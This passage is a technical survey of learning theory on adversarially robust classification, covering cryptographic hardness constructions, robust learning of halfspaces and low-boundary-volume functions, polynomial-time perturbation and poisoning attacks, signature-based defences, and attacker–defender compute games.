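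Degwekar and colleagues also give an example they consider more natural, with no added label bit. One class consists of the codewords of a random linear code, and the other of the same codewords with every bit flipped. Gaussian elimination separates the classes, and a learner can generate new examples of both. But an attacker who flips random bits turns the classification problem into a version of learning parity with noise, which cryptographers believe to be hard.

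The secret key here is a list of parity checks, each on a small, odd number of bits. Every check gives 0 on an unperturbed string of the first class and 1 on one of the second. Suppose there are 3,600 checks on strings of 28,800 bits, and each bit appears in at most 19 checks. An attacker who flips 60 bits can change at most 60 × 19 = 1,140 checks, so a majority of them still gives the right class. The published cut-off is 3,600, but no string can exceed that, so it has to be 1,800. If the attacker can flip a constant fraction of the bits, these sparse checks no longer help. For random linear codes, under a stronger assumption, no efficient robust classifier then exists. The same type of data can therefore go from hard to learn robustly to impossible to classify efficiently as the attack gets stronger.

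### A construction from any hard learning problem

Gourdeau and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a much simpler construction, which starts from any class that is hard to learn without an attacker. To withstand k flips, they repeat each bit 2k + 1 times and append the label. For k = 1, the string 101 with label 1 becomes 111 000 111 1. An attacker with one flip can corrupt the label bit but cannot change the majority in any block.

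An algorithm that could robustly learn the longer strings would also solve the original learning problem. We could classify a new short string by repeating its bits, appending a 0 in place of the unknown label and applying the robust classifier. The resulting string differs from the correctly labelled one in at most one bit, so the robustness guarantee covers it. So if the original class is hard to learn, robustly learning the longer strings must be hard too.

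The true label is the same throughout every perturbation set that matters, so the proof works for error-region risk as well as for errors against the original label. It also works when the learner can request labels for strings it chooses, provided the original class remains hard to learn with such queries. The number of examples needed does not depend on k.

The table compares tasks in which robust learning is infeasible. For tasks with bit strings, the tolerance is the share of bits an attacker may flip when the robust classifier is efficient.

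| Source | What the result assumes | Tolerance of an efficient robust classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and colleagues, hidden directions | the learner is an SQ algorithm | radius up to almost √(ln n), for inputs of length about √n |
| Bubeck and colleagues, trapdoor generator with the repair | quadratic residuosity | a constant share |
| Degwekar and colleagues, pseudorandom function | one-way functions exist | 1/8 |
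| Degwekar and colleagues, linear codes | parity with noise is hard | order 1/√m, for strings of m bits |
| Gourdeau and colleagues, repeated bits | some class is hard to learn | about 1/(2n), for n original bits; more with better codes |

Gourdeau and colleagues also question whether a learner can carry out RERM at all. For real-valued inputs, a perturbation set is infinite, and it is unclear how to compute an arbitrary classifier's robust error even on one example. If the inputs are rational numbers, a search can find a misclassified point if one exists, but may run forever if there is none. Structure such as a known margin can solve this problem for particular classes.

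### Are these tasks too artificial?

Most of these tasks start with a problem that is infeasible to learn even without an attacker, then add a feature that reveals the label. An attacker can remove that feature, so a robust learner has to solve the original problem. The linear codes are an exception, because the attacker's noise creates the difficulty. These existence proofs don't explain why image classifiers are vulnerable, since nothing suggests that ordinary photographs contain encrypted labels.

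None of the papers claims that computational hardness explains the adversarial examples seen in practice. Bubeck and colleagues propose that adversarial examples might be an unavoidable consequence of limited computation, and offer their tasks as evidence that this is possible. They say the most important open question is whether such hardness arises for natural distributions, and add that there is no agreement on what a natural distribution of images is. Gourdeau and colleagues prove only that some robust learning problems are hard if some ordinary learning problems are hard.

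Arguing in the opposite direction, Degwekar and colleagues prove that if a task has an efficient robust classifier that is hard to learn, in their strong sense, then one-way functions exist. The attack turns the two classes into distributions that a robust classifier can separate but no efficient learner can, and cryptographers know how to build a one-way function from such a pair. If the task has some further properties, it also gives a weak form of public-key encryption. They would find it very surprising if classifying images led to cryptography, so they suggest that natural tasks with a robust classifier also have an efficient way to learn one, which nobody has found yet.

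That suggestion depends on a demanding definition of hardness, under which a single efficient attack must defeat every efficiently learned classifier without being tailored to any of them. Attacks on neural networks usually follow the gradients of the network under attack, so they may not meet this requirement. Degwekar and colleagues do not know whether hardness would still imply cryptography if the attack could be tailored to each classifier. Their definition also requires randomly generated tasks to be hard, whereas the construction by Gourdeau and colleagues needs only a hard worst case. Real image data could therefore be hard to classify robustly without yielding a new cipher.

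### Hardness for more natural classes

Recent work on halfspaces comes closer to ordinary machine learning, but it does not show that robustness makes learning hard. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) studies Gaussian inputs when an adversary corrupts the labels but not the inputs. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025) gives an algorithm that learns robustly on Gaussian inputs in time n^Õ(1/α²), where α is the permitted excess error and Õ hides logarithmic factors. This nearly matches the SQ lower bound for ordinary agnostic learning. Learning is already prohibitively slow for small α without an attacker, and robustness adds little to the running time.

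*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) gives a more general reason for optimism when inputs are Gaussian. Robust classifiers then have boundaries with small Gaussian surface area, which measures how much of the boundary lies where inputs are common. Efficient algorithms can match the accuracy of these classifiers, even in the agnostic setting. This result does not apply to the hidden-direction task because its inputs are not Gaussian along u. In the small version with A and B, no input lies within 0.36 of the robust classifier's boundary, but about 73% of Gaussian inputs would.

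An efficient learner can match the accuracy of the best robust classifier and still output a classifier that is not robust. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* asks whether some classes of robust functions can be learned efficiently only by outputting non-robust classifiers. It also asks whether every robust function has a good approximation that is both robust and easy to compute. If some robust function had no such approximation, the gap between existence and computation would also occur for Gaussian data, without a planted clue.

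## For which problems are efficient robust learners known?

Halfspaces are the best-understood case. If some halfspace has zero robust error, an efficient algorithm can find one with low robust error for any data distribution and most standard attackers. Nearly the same is true if some labels are wrong at random. If labels can be wrong in any pattern, the known robust learners need either strong assumptions about the inputs or a running time that grows exponentially as the attacker's radius shrinks.

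### Using attacks to find a halfspace

A halfspace with weight vector w predicts +1 where w·x > 0 and −1 elsewhere. It makes no robust error on (x, y) when y(w·z) > 0 for every z in U(x). Each z gives one linear inequality in w, so RERM in the realisable setting has to solve a system of infinitely many such inequalities.

The ellipsoid method can solve such a system without listing it. It keeps an ellipsoid that contains solutions and tests the centre. If it finds an inequality that the centre violates, it discards about half of the ellipsoid. Here, a violated inequality is a successful attack. Suppose the input (1, 2) has label + and an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 1.2. The halfspace w = (1, 0) fails at z = (−0.2, 2). Every robust halfspace must satisfy −0.2w₁ + 2w₂ > 0, which rules out (1, 0) and many others. The halfspace w = (1, 1) passes because w·z is still positive,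 at 0.6, for the worst perturbation, z = (−0.2, 0.8).

*Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (Montasser, Goel and colleagues, 2020) shows that, when some halfspace has zero robust error, halfspaces can be robustly learned efficiently if the perturbation sets U(x) have an efficient separation oracle. This procedure either confirms that a point lies in U(x) or returns a hyperplane separating the point from U(x). Balls in the usual norms have one. The sets need not be convex, because a halfspace that is correct on all of U(x) is also correct on its convex hull, so an oracle for the hull is enough. The condition is also close to necessary, since any efficient way to compute the robust error of halfspaces on single examples yields an approximate separation oracle.

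Montasser and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan that robust learning is intractable for classifiers that threshold a quadratic polynomial, whose boundaries can be curved, when an attacker can change every coordinate by a limited amount. The result assumes NP ≠ RP (a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP) and holds even if the learner only has to do slightly better than chance. Ordinary learning is efficient for this class in the realisable setting. Finding the worst perturbation is itself hard, because it means optimising a quadratic function over a cube.

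### Labels that are wrong at random

Suppose some halfspace is perfectly robust at radius r, but each label is then flipped with probability η < 1/2. The inequalities no longer have a common solution, so the ellipsoid method fails.

Montasser and colleagues minimise a modified hinge loss instead. They scale w so that an attacker can lower any margin y(w·x) by exactly r, which makes a halfspace robust on an example when the example's margin exceeds r. The ordinary hinge loss max(0, 1 − margin/r) handles flipped labels badly because a flipped label far from the boundary incurs a large loss. The modified loss multiplies the hinge loss by 1 − λ below margin r and keeps falling with slope −λ/r beyond it, where λ is slightly above η. The table gives the average loss for η = 0.1, with λ rounded to 0.1.

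| Margin measured with the correct label | Hinge loss | Modified loss |
|---|---|---|
| −r | 1.80 | 1.62 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| r | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 5r | 0.60 | 0.18 |

Under the hinge loss, moving an input from margin r to 5r triples its average loss, so the minimiser may misclassify inputs near the boundary in exchange for smaller margins on distant ones. The modified loss avoids this problem and is still convex.

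For inputs of norm at most 1, the resulting halfspace has robust error at most η + α at radius r/2, in time polynomial in the dimension n, 1/α, 1/r and 1/(1 − 2η). The radius can be any fixed fraction of r below 1. (Montasser and colleagues state their general theorem for the full radius, but the proof gives only the smaller one.)

### Labels that are wrong in any pattern

In the agnostic setting, halfspaces are hard to learn even without an attacker. Robust learning can be easier, because the learner only has to compete with halfspaces that are at least r away from most inputs. If inputs have Euclidean length at most 1, projecting them onto roughly 1/r² random directions approximately preserves these distances. The learner can then search a space whose dimension hardly depends on n, but this takes time exponential in that dimension.

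*Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (2019) shows that proper learners cannot do much better, by giving nearly matching upper and lower bounds on the running time of learners whose error is within a constant factor of the best. It leaves open the exact complexity for improper learners. *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2020) also gives an algorithm and a nearly matching hardness result, for attackers limited in ℓp norm. Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi conclude that learning is provably harder when the attacker can change every coordinate by up to r than when the limit is in an ℓp norm with 2 ≤ p < ∞.

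These bounds assume inputs in a ball of radius 1. A typical Gaussian input in n dimensions has length about √n, so scaling it to length 1 also divides the attacker's radius by about √n. Lange and Vasilyan calculate in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* that the running time then becomes exponential in √n.

### Accurate but fragile polynomials

For Gaussian inputs, polynomial regression learns halfspaces much faster. It fits a polynomial p of degree about 1/α² by minimising the average of |p(x) − y|, then outputs + where p exceeds a threshold. This works because the target is robust to random noise. Small random noise rarely changes a halfspace's output, so a low-degree polynomial can approximate the halfspace well. However, the learned classifier is not a halfspace and may not be robust.

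Boundary volume, the probability that an input lies within distance r of a point with a different output, measures this fragility. The robust error is at most the ordinary error plus the boundary volume. For a halfspace and standard Gaussian inputs, the boundary volume is at most 0.8r. Lange and Vasilyan contrast halfspaces with the sign of the product x₁x₂⋯x_k, where k = 1/α². An attacker can flip this function's output by pushing any one of the k coordinates across 0. With α = 0.1 and r = 0.01, its boundary volume is 55%, compared with at most 0.8% for a halfspace.

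That product does not resemble a halfspace, but a polynomial close to a halfspace can also be fragile. For example, one classifier matches the halfspace x₁ > 0 except in 41 thin strips, where x₂ is within 0.001 of −4, −3.8, …, 3.8 or 4 and the output is reversed. This classifier is the sign of a degree-83 polynomial. It disagrees with the halfspace on only about 1% of Gaussian inputs, but more than 99.99% of inputs lie within 0.1 of a point with a different output. Regression need not return this polynomial, but its accuracy guarantee allows it to.

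A proper learner avoids this problem because every halfspace is robust on Gaussian data. The best known proper agnostic learner took time about n^(1/α⁴) until 2026, when Tikhonov and Vasilyan lowered the exponent to order log(1/α)/α² for Gaussian inputs, which is nearly the exponent for regression. For the broader family of distributions in the 2025 paper, Lange and Vasilyan knew of no proper agnostic learner that runs in less than exponential time in n.

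### Making regression robust for halfspaces

Lange and Vasilyan allow any log-concave distribution (one whose density has a concave logarithm) with mean 0, variance 1 in every direction and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Examples are the Gaussian itself and the uniform distribution on a suitably scaled cube. Their learner's ordinary error is within order α of the best halfspace's, and its boundary volume is of order r + α. It takes time n^Õ(1/α²), as ordinary regression does. (Their informal theorem gives the boundary volume as order r, without the α.)

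The algorithm has three steps:

1. **Constrained regression.** Checking every perturbation of a polynomial is infeasible, but random noise is easy to test. The regression limits how often noise of width proportional to r changes the output on average. It also limits the share of isolated inputs, where noise changes the output most of the time. Both limits have convex versions, so the problem remains solvable.
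2. **Rounding.** A random threshold gives the right error, noise sensitivity and share of isolated inputs on average, but perhaps no single threshold achieves all three. Some weighted mixture of four thresholds does. To get a deterministic classifier, the algorithm cuts space into four parallel slabs and uses one threshold in each. Using many more slabs would create too much new boundary.
3. **Local correction.** For each input, the algorithm estimates how often noise changes the output, and reverses the output if this happens too often. It fixes the random seed in advance, so the final classifier is deterministic.

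Suppose the noise in the last step is ten times as wide as r, and at most 10% of noisy copies of x get a different output from x. Let z be a point within r of x whose output differs from that of x. Moving the centre of the noise from x to z changes the probability of any event by at most 4 percentage points. At least 86% of the noisy copies of z therefore get the same output as x, so a corrector with a cut-off of 80% reverses the output at z and removes the disagreement. This corrector is similar to the majority vote in randomised smoothing.

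Correction can destroy other robust functions. For example, suppose a classifier outputs + only between two parallel planes r/100 apart. Its boundary volume is small, but noise almost always moves points in this band out of it, so the corrector changes their output to − and the classifier becomes constant. If α is much smaller than r, the band can contain more probability than the permitted extra error.

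### Learning any function with bounded boundary volume

In *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, a preprint of November 2026, Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan remove the restriction to halfspaces for Gaussian inputs. For K ≥ 1, they consider the class of all functions whose boundary volume is at most Kr at every radius r. Let opt be the lowest ordinary error in this class. With high probability, their learner outputs a classifier with

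ordinary error ≤ opt + α, and boundary volume of order Kr,

in time n^Õ(K²/α² + K⁴r²/α⁴). If Kr is at most of order α, the exponent simplifies to K²/α². In general it is at most K²/α⁴, because the guarantee is trivial when r exceeds 1/K. Choosing α = Kr gives a classifier with robust error at most opt plus order Kr, in time n^Õ(1/r²).

So for Gaussian data, efficient learners for classes of this kind never have to output fragile classifiers, and every function in such a class has a robust approximation that can be computed within these time bounds.

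The table compares the exponents of n for small r with SQ lower bounds, which apply to agnostic learning even without a robustness requirement. All entries omit constants, and the upper bounds also omit some logarithmic factors.

| Class | K | Exponent of the robust learner | SQ lower bound on the exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All functions with boundary volume at most Kr | K | K²/α² | K²/α² |
| Euclidean balls | constant | 1/α² | 1/α² |
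| Any combination of m halfspaces | m | m²/α² | m²/α² |
| Intersections of m halfspaces | √(log m) | (log m)/α² | (log m)/(log log m) + 1/α² |
| Boxes aligned with the axes | √(log n) | (log n)/α² | log(1/α) |
| Convex sets | n^(1/4) | √n/α² | √n/(log n) + 1/α² |

For the full class, robustness therefore adds almost nothing to the running time when r is small. For larger r, a gap remains between α² and α⁴. For boxes, the lower bound is too far below the upper bound to give much indication of whether the algorithm is close to optimal.

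### An extra coordinate that certifies robustness

Suppose the labels are 0 and 1, and a polynomial p varies between 0.30 and 0.35 over the ball of radius r around x. If we threshold p at a uniformly random value between 0 and 1, the output can change within the ball only if the threshold falls between 0.30 and 0.35, which has probability 0.05. The boundary volume, averaged over thresholds, is therefore at most the average range of p over balls of radius r. We would like to fit a polynomial with a small average range, but computing that range is NP-hard.

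Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan instead fit a polynomial Q(x, a) with one extra coordinate a. The predictor is Q(x, 0), and the values at a = −r and a = r bound its range. They require that

length of the gradient of Q in x ≤ derivative of Q in a.

Under this condition, Q(x, −r) ≤ Q(z, 0) ≤ Q(x, r) for every z within distance r of x. Along the straight line from (x, r) to (z, 0), a falls by r while the input moves by at most r. The change in the input can raise Q no faster than the fall in a lowers it, so Q never increases, which gives the upper bound. The same argument along the line from (x, −r) to (z, 0), with a rising instead of falling, gives the lower bound.

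Let s be the signed distance from x to the boundary of a halfspace, and let Φ be the normal distribution function. Then Q = Φ((s + a)/0.1) satisfies the condition exactly. With r = 0.05, the certified range is 0.994 to 1.000 at s = 0.3 and 0.31 to 0.69 at the boundary. Its average width over Gaussian inputs is 0.040, the same as the halfspace's boundary volume. The method thus allows p to rise steeply near the boundary, which a fixed limit on its slope would prevent.

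The training data contain labels but not distances to the boundary, so they don't specify what Q should be at a = r. The learner compensates by imposing the gradient condition. This condition is convex in the coefficients of Q, so the learner can minimise the average of |Q(x, 0) − y| subject to it and a limit on the average width.

An exact solution may not be a low-degree polynomial, so the running time depends on the degree needed to approximate one. The proof smooths the target function with noise of width σ. This changes the function's output on a fraction of about Kσ of the inputs, so σ can be at most about α/K. A polynomial of degree about 1/σ² = K²/α² then approximates the smoothed function accurately. The polynomial may violate the gradient condition slightly, but the violation must be exponentially small in r²/σ² for the bounds to hold around nearly all inputs. This adds about r²/σ⁴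 = K⁴r²/α⁴ to the degree.

Rounding now needs only three thresholds and no local correction, so narrow bands are no longer a problem. Up to 24 parallel planes separate the regions that use different thresholds. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan credit the idea of the extra coordinate to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, and take responsibility for the proofs.

### Strong assumptions and large exponents

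These algorithms are far too slow for images. With α = 0.1 and K = 1, the degree is about 100 if we ignore constants and logarithms. A polynomial of degree 100 has about 47 trillion coefficients in 10 variables, and more than 10^190 in 3,072 variables. Halving α quadruples the degree. The SQ lower bounds suggest that no standard method can avoid this growth in the agnostic setting, with or without an attacker.

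The constants in the boundary volume matter too. The 24 planes alone can contribute up to 19r, whereas a halfspace has at most 0.8r.

The running-time analysis also depends on Gaussian inputs. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan extend it to some log-concave distributions, but the extension depends on a polynomial approximation result that Bizeul and Klartag announced in September 2026. Learning the full class efficiently requires some assumption about the input distribution. If the inputs are exponentially many far-apart points, any assignment of labels to them is robust to small perturbations. Each training example then reveals the label of only one point, so learning can take exponentially many examples. This is consistent with the sample bounds for classes of finite VC dimension, because the functions here can label those points in every possible way, which makes the VC dimension at least the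 number of points.

### Testing and repairing a given classifier

Another approach starts with an already trained classifier. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan describe unpublished work by Cai, Mamali and colleagues on "testable sanitization". The algorithm receives a classifier that supposedly has small boundary volume, and samples from the data distribution. It must either reject the classifier or output a similar one that does have small boundary volume, and it may not reject a classifier that meets the promised conditions. The algorithm can query the original classifier on any input, and the repaired version also queries it.

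This works for every data distribution, but the repaired classifier's guaranteed radius is about √n times smaller than the promised one. For an image with 3,072 pixel values, a promised radius of 1 shrinks to about 0.018. Cai and colleagues show that a reduction of this order is unavoidable in general, up to logarithmic factors. Unless further conditions hold, the repaired classifier may also disagree with the original on a share of inputs that depends on the bound on the boundary volume.

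For Gaussian inputs, the learner with the extra coordinate can do a similar job without reducing the radius. A user labels fresh Gaussian inputs with the supplied classifier and uses the learner to train a replacement on them. The replacement's boundary volume is of order Kr even if the supplied classifier is fragile, and its predictions are similar to the supplied classifier's if that classifier is close to some function in the class. This limits the harm from a backdoor, a hidden weakness that lets whoever planted it change the output with a tiny change to the input. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors cannot be detected efficiently, but the replacement's guarantee does not require detecting them.

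The structure of the 2025 learner's output also lets a user check the robustness of a model trained by an untrusted company. Lange and Vasilyan describe a test that rejects any input with a differently labelled point within distance r. If the company ran the algorithm honestly, the test rejects only a fraction of order r + α of inputs. The test is efficient and deterministic if P = BPP, meaning that randomness gives efficient algorithms no essential advantage. It verifies only robustness, so the user still has to trust the company's claim about accuracy.

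## Does it help if the attacker has limited computing power?

Robust error counts an attack as successful whenever the perturbation set contains a point that the classifier gets wrong, even if finding that point would take billions of years. Cryptography depends on the difference between a successful attack existing and an attacker being able to find it. An attacker with unlimited time could try every key and break an encryption scheme that protects long messages with a short key, yet such schemes are secure in practice. A classifier might be secure in the same way if it had adversarial examples but no attacker could find them. Computational hardness can stop a learner from finding a robust classifier, but in this case it would protect the defender.

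### Finding errors among independent features

This hope fails when the features of an input are independent. By concentration of measure, most such inputs lie within order √n feature changes of an error, if the ordinary error is a fixed positive number. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody proved in 2018 that an attacker can also find an error in polynomial time with order √n changes. If the ordinary error is μ and the attacker wants to raise it to ρ, the attack changes on average at most

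(2/μ) × √(n ln(2/(1 − ρ)))

of the n features. The theorem uses error-region risk and counts any change to a feature as one change, however large. The attacker doesn't need to see inside the classifier, but must be able to draw fresh inputs and to look up both the classifier's output and the true label at any point. A similar attack works for prediction change, where the true labels are unnecessary.

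The attack goes through the features in order and tracks the probability of ending in the error region if the remaining features were random. Suppose the inputs are five random bits, and the classifier is wrong on the six strings with at least four 1s. The probability starts at 6/32, or 0.19. Setting the first bit to 1 raises it to 0.31, and setting the next three bits to 1 raises it to 0.50, 0.75 and 1. On average, two of these four bits are already 1, so the attacker changes two. The attacker can estimate each probability by filling in the remaining bits at random many times and counting the errors.

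For longer inputs, the attacker fixes a threshold τ and changes a feature in two cases:

- Some value of the feature would raise the probability by at least τ. The attacker chooses that value.
- The actual value would lower the probability by at least τ. The attacker replaces it with one that does not lower it.

Each intervention raises the probability by at least τ on average, and the total rise is at most 1 − μ, so the average number of interventions is at most (1 − μ)/τ. The features that the attacker doesn't change each move the probability by less than τ, and these moves largely cancel. By Azuma's inequality, they add up to a fall of μ or more with probability at most e^(−μ²/(2nτ²)). If τ is a small enough multiple of μ/√n, the attack almost always succeeds, and it needs on the order of √n/μ changes on average.

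Mahloujifar and Mahmoody adapted this method from work on coin tossing by Kalai, Komargodski and Raz. In a coin-tossing protocol, n people each announce a random message, and a fixed rule turns the messages into heads or tails. A cheat who can corrupt about √n of the people can make one result almost certain. Here the messages are the features, and heads means the classifier is wrong. Kalai and colleagues' general attack takes exponential time and cannot always choose which result to force. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody remove both limits by letting the attacker see each message before deciding whether to replace it, which is realistic for an attacker who has the whole input.

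The guarantee is much weaker than the existence result at realistic sizes. The table compares the two for an attacker who wants to succeed on 99% of inputs, with the existence result calculated from McDiarmid's inequality.

| Features | Ordinary error | Changes within which an error exists | Average changes by the polynomial-time attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 259 | 4,604 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 304 | no useful bound |
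| 1,000,000 | 10% | 2,590 | 46,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 3,035 | 460,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 1% | 30,349 | 4.6 million |

If the inputs are uniformly random bits, an attacker can simply draw random strings until the classifier gets one wrong, and submit that string. This changes about half the bits. With 10,000 bits and an ordinary error of 10%, the theorem's bound of 4,604 changes is only slightly better than the 5,000 this simple attack needs. The proven running time also grows like n^12, which is 10^48 for n = 10,000. The actual attack may do better than these bounds. The theorem mainly shows that no defence for independent features can become exponentially hard to break as inputs get longer.

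The argument fails without independence. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph depend on each other, so once the attacker has changed one, the original pixels that follow are no longer a typical random continuation, and the attacker's estimates don't apply to them.

Training examples are usually independent, even when the pixels within each one are not. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody use this independence to construct a second attack, on the training data, that works for any data distribution. If a learner has a fixed positive probability of misclassifying a chosen input, an attacker can raise that probability close to 1 in polynomial time by replacing on the order of √m of the m training examples with other correctly labelled ones.

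### Signing the inputs

A defender who can choose the format of the inputs can do much better. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret signing key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching verification key can check the signature. Without the signing key, no efficient algorithm can produce a valid signature for a new message.

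They start from any classification task and any classifier for it, however fragile, and build a new task:

1. Draw an input x with its label from the original task.
2. Generate a fresh pair of keys and sign x.
3. Encode the verification key with an error-correcting code, so that it remains readable after many bit flips.
4. Publish x, the signature and the encoded key together as the new input, with the original label.

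The new classifier decodes the key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, it applies the original classifier to x. Otherwise, it outputs a special symbol that means "tampered".

Suppose x has 1,000 bits, the signature has 512, and the code stores the verification key in 10,000 bits and tolerates 1,000 flips. Suppose also that 10 flips in x are enough to fool the original classifier. An attacker with unlimited time can make those 10 flips, search for a signature that fits the changed x, and write it in, using at most 522 flips. An efficient attacker cannot find such a signature, even with 1,000 flips. Replacing the verification key with one whose signing key the attacker knows takes more than 1,000 flips because of the code.

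Because each input has its own fresh keys, it contains what the classifier needs to check it, and anyone can generate more examples. If all inputs shared one pair of keys, the learner would need to know the verification key in addition to the examples, and only the holder of the secret key could generate examples.

Garg and colleagues prove that an efficient attacker who stays within the code's tolerance can raise the new classifier's error only negligibly above the original classifier's ordinary error. Signatures exist if one-way functions do, but the proof needs very short signatures, which require one-way functions that take exponential time to invert.

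This robustness is unusual because the defence works by refusing to answer. In the example, the attacker can replace all 1,000 bits of x, so no classifier could recover the original label from the altered x. Under Garg and colleagues' definition, an attack counts only if the classifier outputs a wrong label, and "tampered" is not a wrong label. (It does count as an error on an unchanged input, so a classifier can't succeed by rejecting everything.) A single flip in x, malicious or accidental, is enough to prevent an answer. This may be acceptable for a system that can ask for the input again, but a car that has to react to a traffic sign needs a label.

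Garg and colleagues also give a construction that always outputs a label. An input's label is 1 if its signature is valid and 0 otherwise. The input contains encoded versions of x and the verification key, along with many copies of the signature, and the classifier outputs 1 if any copy is valid. With 10,000 copies, an attacker with 1,000 flips can spoil at most 1,000 copies, so the classifier still outputs 1 on an input with label 1. The attacker has to forge a signature to change the output from 0 to 1. An attacker with unlimited computing power can forge one in a single copy with at most 512 flips, which gives a robust error of 1/2 when the labels are balanced.

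That gap between the two attackers comes from the choice of classifier, though. A classifier that takes a majority over the 10,000 copies would resist even the unbounded attacker, since 1,000 flips can change at most 1,000 copies. The construction proves that a classifier's safety can depend on the attacker having limited computing power, but for this task an equally simple classifier is safe without that limit.

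Garg and colleagues construct a task where limiting the attacker's computing power matters for every classifier that a learner could find. They start with a task for which robust learning is infeasible, such as one with an added bit that reveals the label, and add signatures to it. An unbounded attacker can defeat every classifier that an efficient learner outputs, but a classifier that checks the signature and reads the added bit resists all efficient attackers. A classifier that resists even unbounded attackers may exist, but no efficient learner can find it.

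### Why the attack fails on signed inputs

The two results don't conflict, because the features of a signed input are far from independent. The attack on independent features repeatedly completes the input at random and measures how often the classifier errs. If the attacker completes a signed input at random, the signature is almost never valid, so the classifier outputs "tampered" nearly every time. The estimated error rates are then all close to zero and don't show the attacker what to change.

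When the bits are independent and uniform, every string is equally likely, so a classifier can't tell that an input has been changed. Signatures make valid inputs extremely rare among all strings, and make it hard to produce one valid input from another. The 2018 paper defines success by the true label of the perturbed point and the 2019 paper by the original label, but this doesn't explain their different results. A defence like this one needs dependence between features, but dependence alone isn't enough, because an attacker can easily imitate some kinds of it.

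### Such a defence requires hard problems

Garg and colleagues also prove a converse. If unbounded attackers succeed noticeably more often than efficient ones against some efficient learner, then NP contains problems that are hard on average. These are problems whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find, even for typical instances.

Suppose efficient attackers succeed on at most 5% of inputs and unbounded attackers on 60%. Given a trained classifier h and an example (x, y), it is easy to check whether a perturbed input x′ is close enough to x and whether h(x′) is wrong. The Cook–Levin reduction, a standard tool of complexity theory, turns this check into a logical formula whose solutions are exactly the successful attacks. About 60% of the formulas produced this way have a solution, but no efficient algorithm solves more than 5% of them.

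The next step combines many formulas into one puzzle. To solve it, an algorithm must find solutions to at least 32.5% of the formulas. Almost every such puzzle has a solution, because about 60% of its formulas are solvable. When many puzzles are combined, an efficient algorithm has only a negligible chance of solving them all. The argument requires efficient ways to generate examples and check distances.

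If P = NP, limits on an attacker's computing power give an efficient classifier no protection. Worst-case hardness isn't enough to protect it either, because finding the worst perturbation can be NP-hard in general but easy for most inputs, and an attacker needs only a perturbation that works. Garg and colleagues left open whether this kind of robustness also implies one-way functions. The puzzles don't provide them directly, because cryptography requires a way to generate a problem together with its solution, and nobody knows the solutions to these puzzles.

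### When one side has more computing power

So far the attacker has been either efficient or unlimited. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2026) instead compares attackers and defenders by the number of logic gates in their circuits. It also lets the attacker submit any input that is hard to tell from a natural one, rather than a small perturbation of a given input.

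The attacker and the defender each have their own definition of winning. In a transferable attack, the attacker sends inputs without seeing any model. The attack succeeds if every defender up to a given size gets many of these inputs wrong and flags them as suspicious about as often as natural inputs. In an adversarial defence, the defender publishes an accurate model and a rule for flagging inputs, keeping only some random bits secret. The defence succeeds if, against every attacker up to a given size, either the model gets most of the attacker's inputs right or the rule flags them at a different rate from natural inputs.

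When the task is to learn a threshold on the line, one defence works however much computing power the attacker has. If the training examples show that the threshold lies between 0.48 and 0.50, the defender flags every input in that interval and no others. The model can be wrong only in that interval, so the defender flags every successful attack but few natural inputs.

Public-key encryption can be used to build a task with a transferable attack. Each natural input consists of a public key, a visible bit and an encryption of the same bit, and the true label is the encrypted bit. A model that reads the visible bit makes no errors on natural inputs. But an attacker can encrypt one random bit and show another, chosen independently. No efficient defender can tell that the two bits are unrelated, or guess the label correctly more than half the time. The attacker can create these inputs because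 anyone with the public key can encrypt, whereas only the holder of a secret key can produce the signatures that protect a classifier.

The main theorem for classification needs no cryptographic assumption. It states that every task that small enough circuits can learn has either a transferable attack or a defence. For every size S, one of the two exists with on the order of S gates and beats every opponent with up to about √S gates, apart from a logarithmic factor. If the attack or defence has a trillion gates, for example, the guarantee covers only opponents with fewer than a million.

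The proof treats the contest between small attackers and small defenders as a zero-sum game, in which each side has an optimal random mixture of circuits. A mixture of only about √S circuits is nearly optimal. Each circuit has about √S gates, so the whole mixture has about S gates, which gives the quadratic advantage. If the game favours the attackers, their mixture is a transferable attack. If it favours the defenders, the defence publishes an ordinary learned model and tosses a secret coin to decide whether to flag the inputs that the mixture flags or those where the mixture's label differs from the model's. Each input has only one correct label, so when the labels differ, at least one is wrong.

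A "defence" in this sense can be very weak. Under one version of the theorem, with the error parameter set to 1%, an attack counts as defeated if the model errs on fewer than 25% of the attacker's inputs, or if the flag rates differ by at least 0.005 percentage points. In the second case, the model might be wrong on all of the attacker's inputs, and detecting so small a difference could take on the order of 100 million inputs.

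In generative tasks, a question can have many correct answers. Gluch and colleagues construct one such task that has neither a transferable attack nor a defence when the advantage is slightly less than quadratic. Each question contains a certified point ℓ steps into a long computation, and a correct answer is a certified point at least √ℓ steps further on. An attacker can feed a published model's answers back to it as new questions. After about 2√S correct answers, the model would have to supply a point beyond S steps, which it cannot do with a training budget of S, so it fails at some point before then. Encryption prevents the defender from telling how far along the computation a question is.

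However, a defender who can compute after seeing the question only needs to continue from the given point, which takes order √S steps. Therefore, no attack of order S gates transfers to all defenders of roughly √S gates, even though the attacker has more computing power than these defenders and every published model within the training budget is vulnerable.

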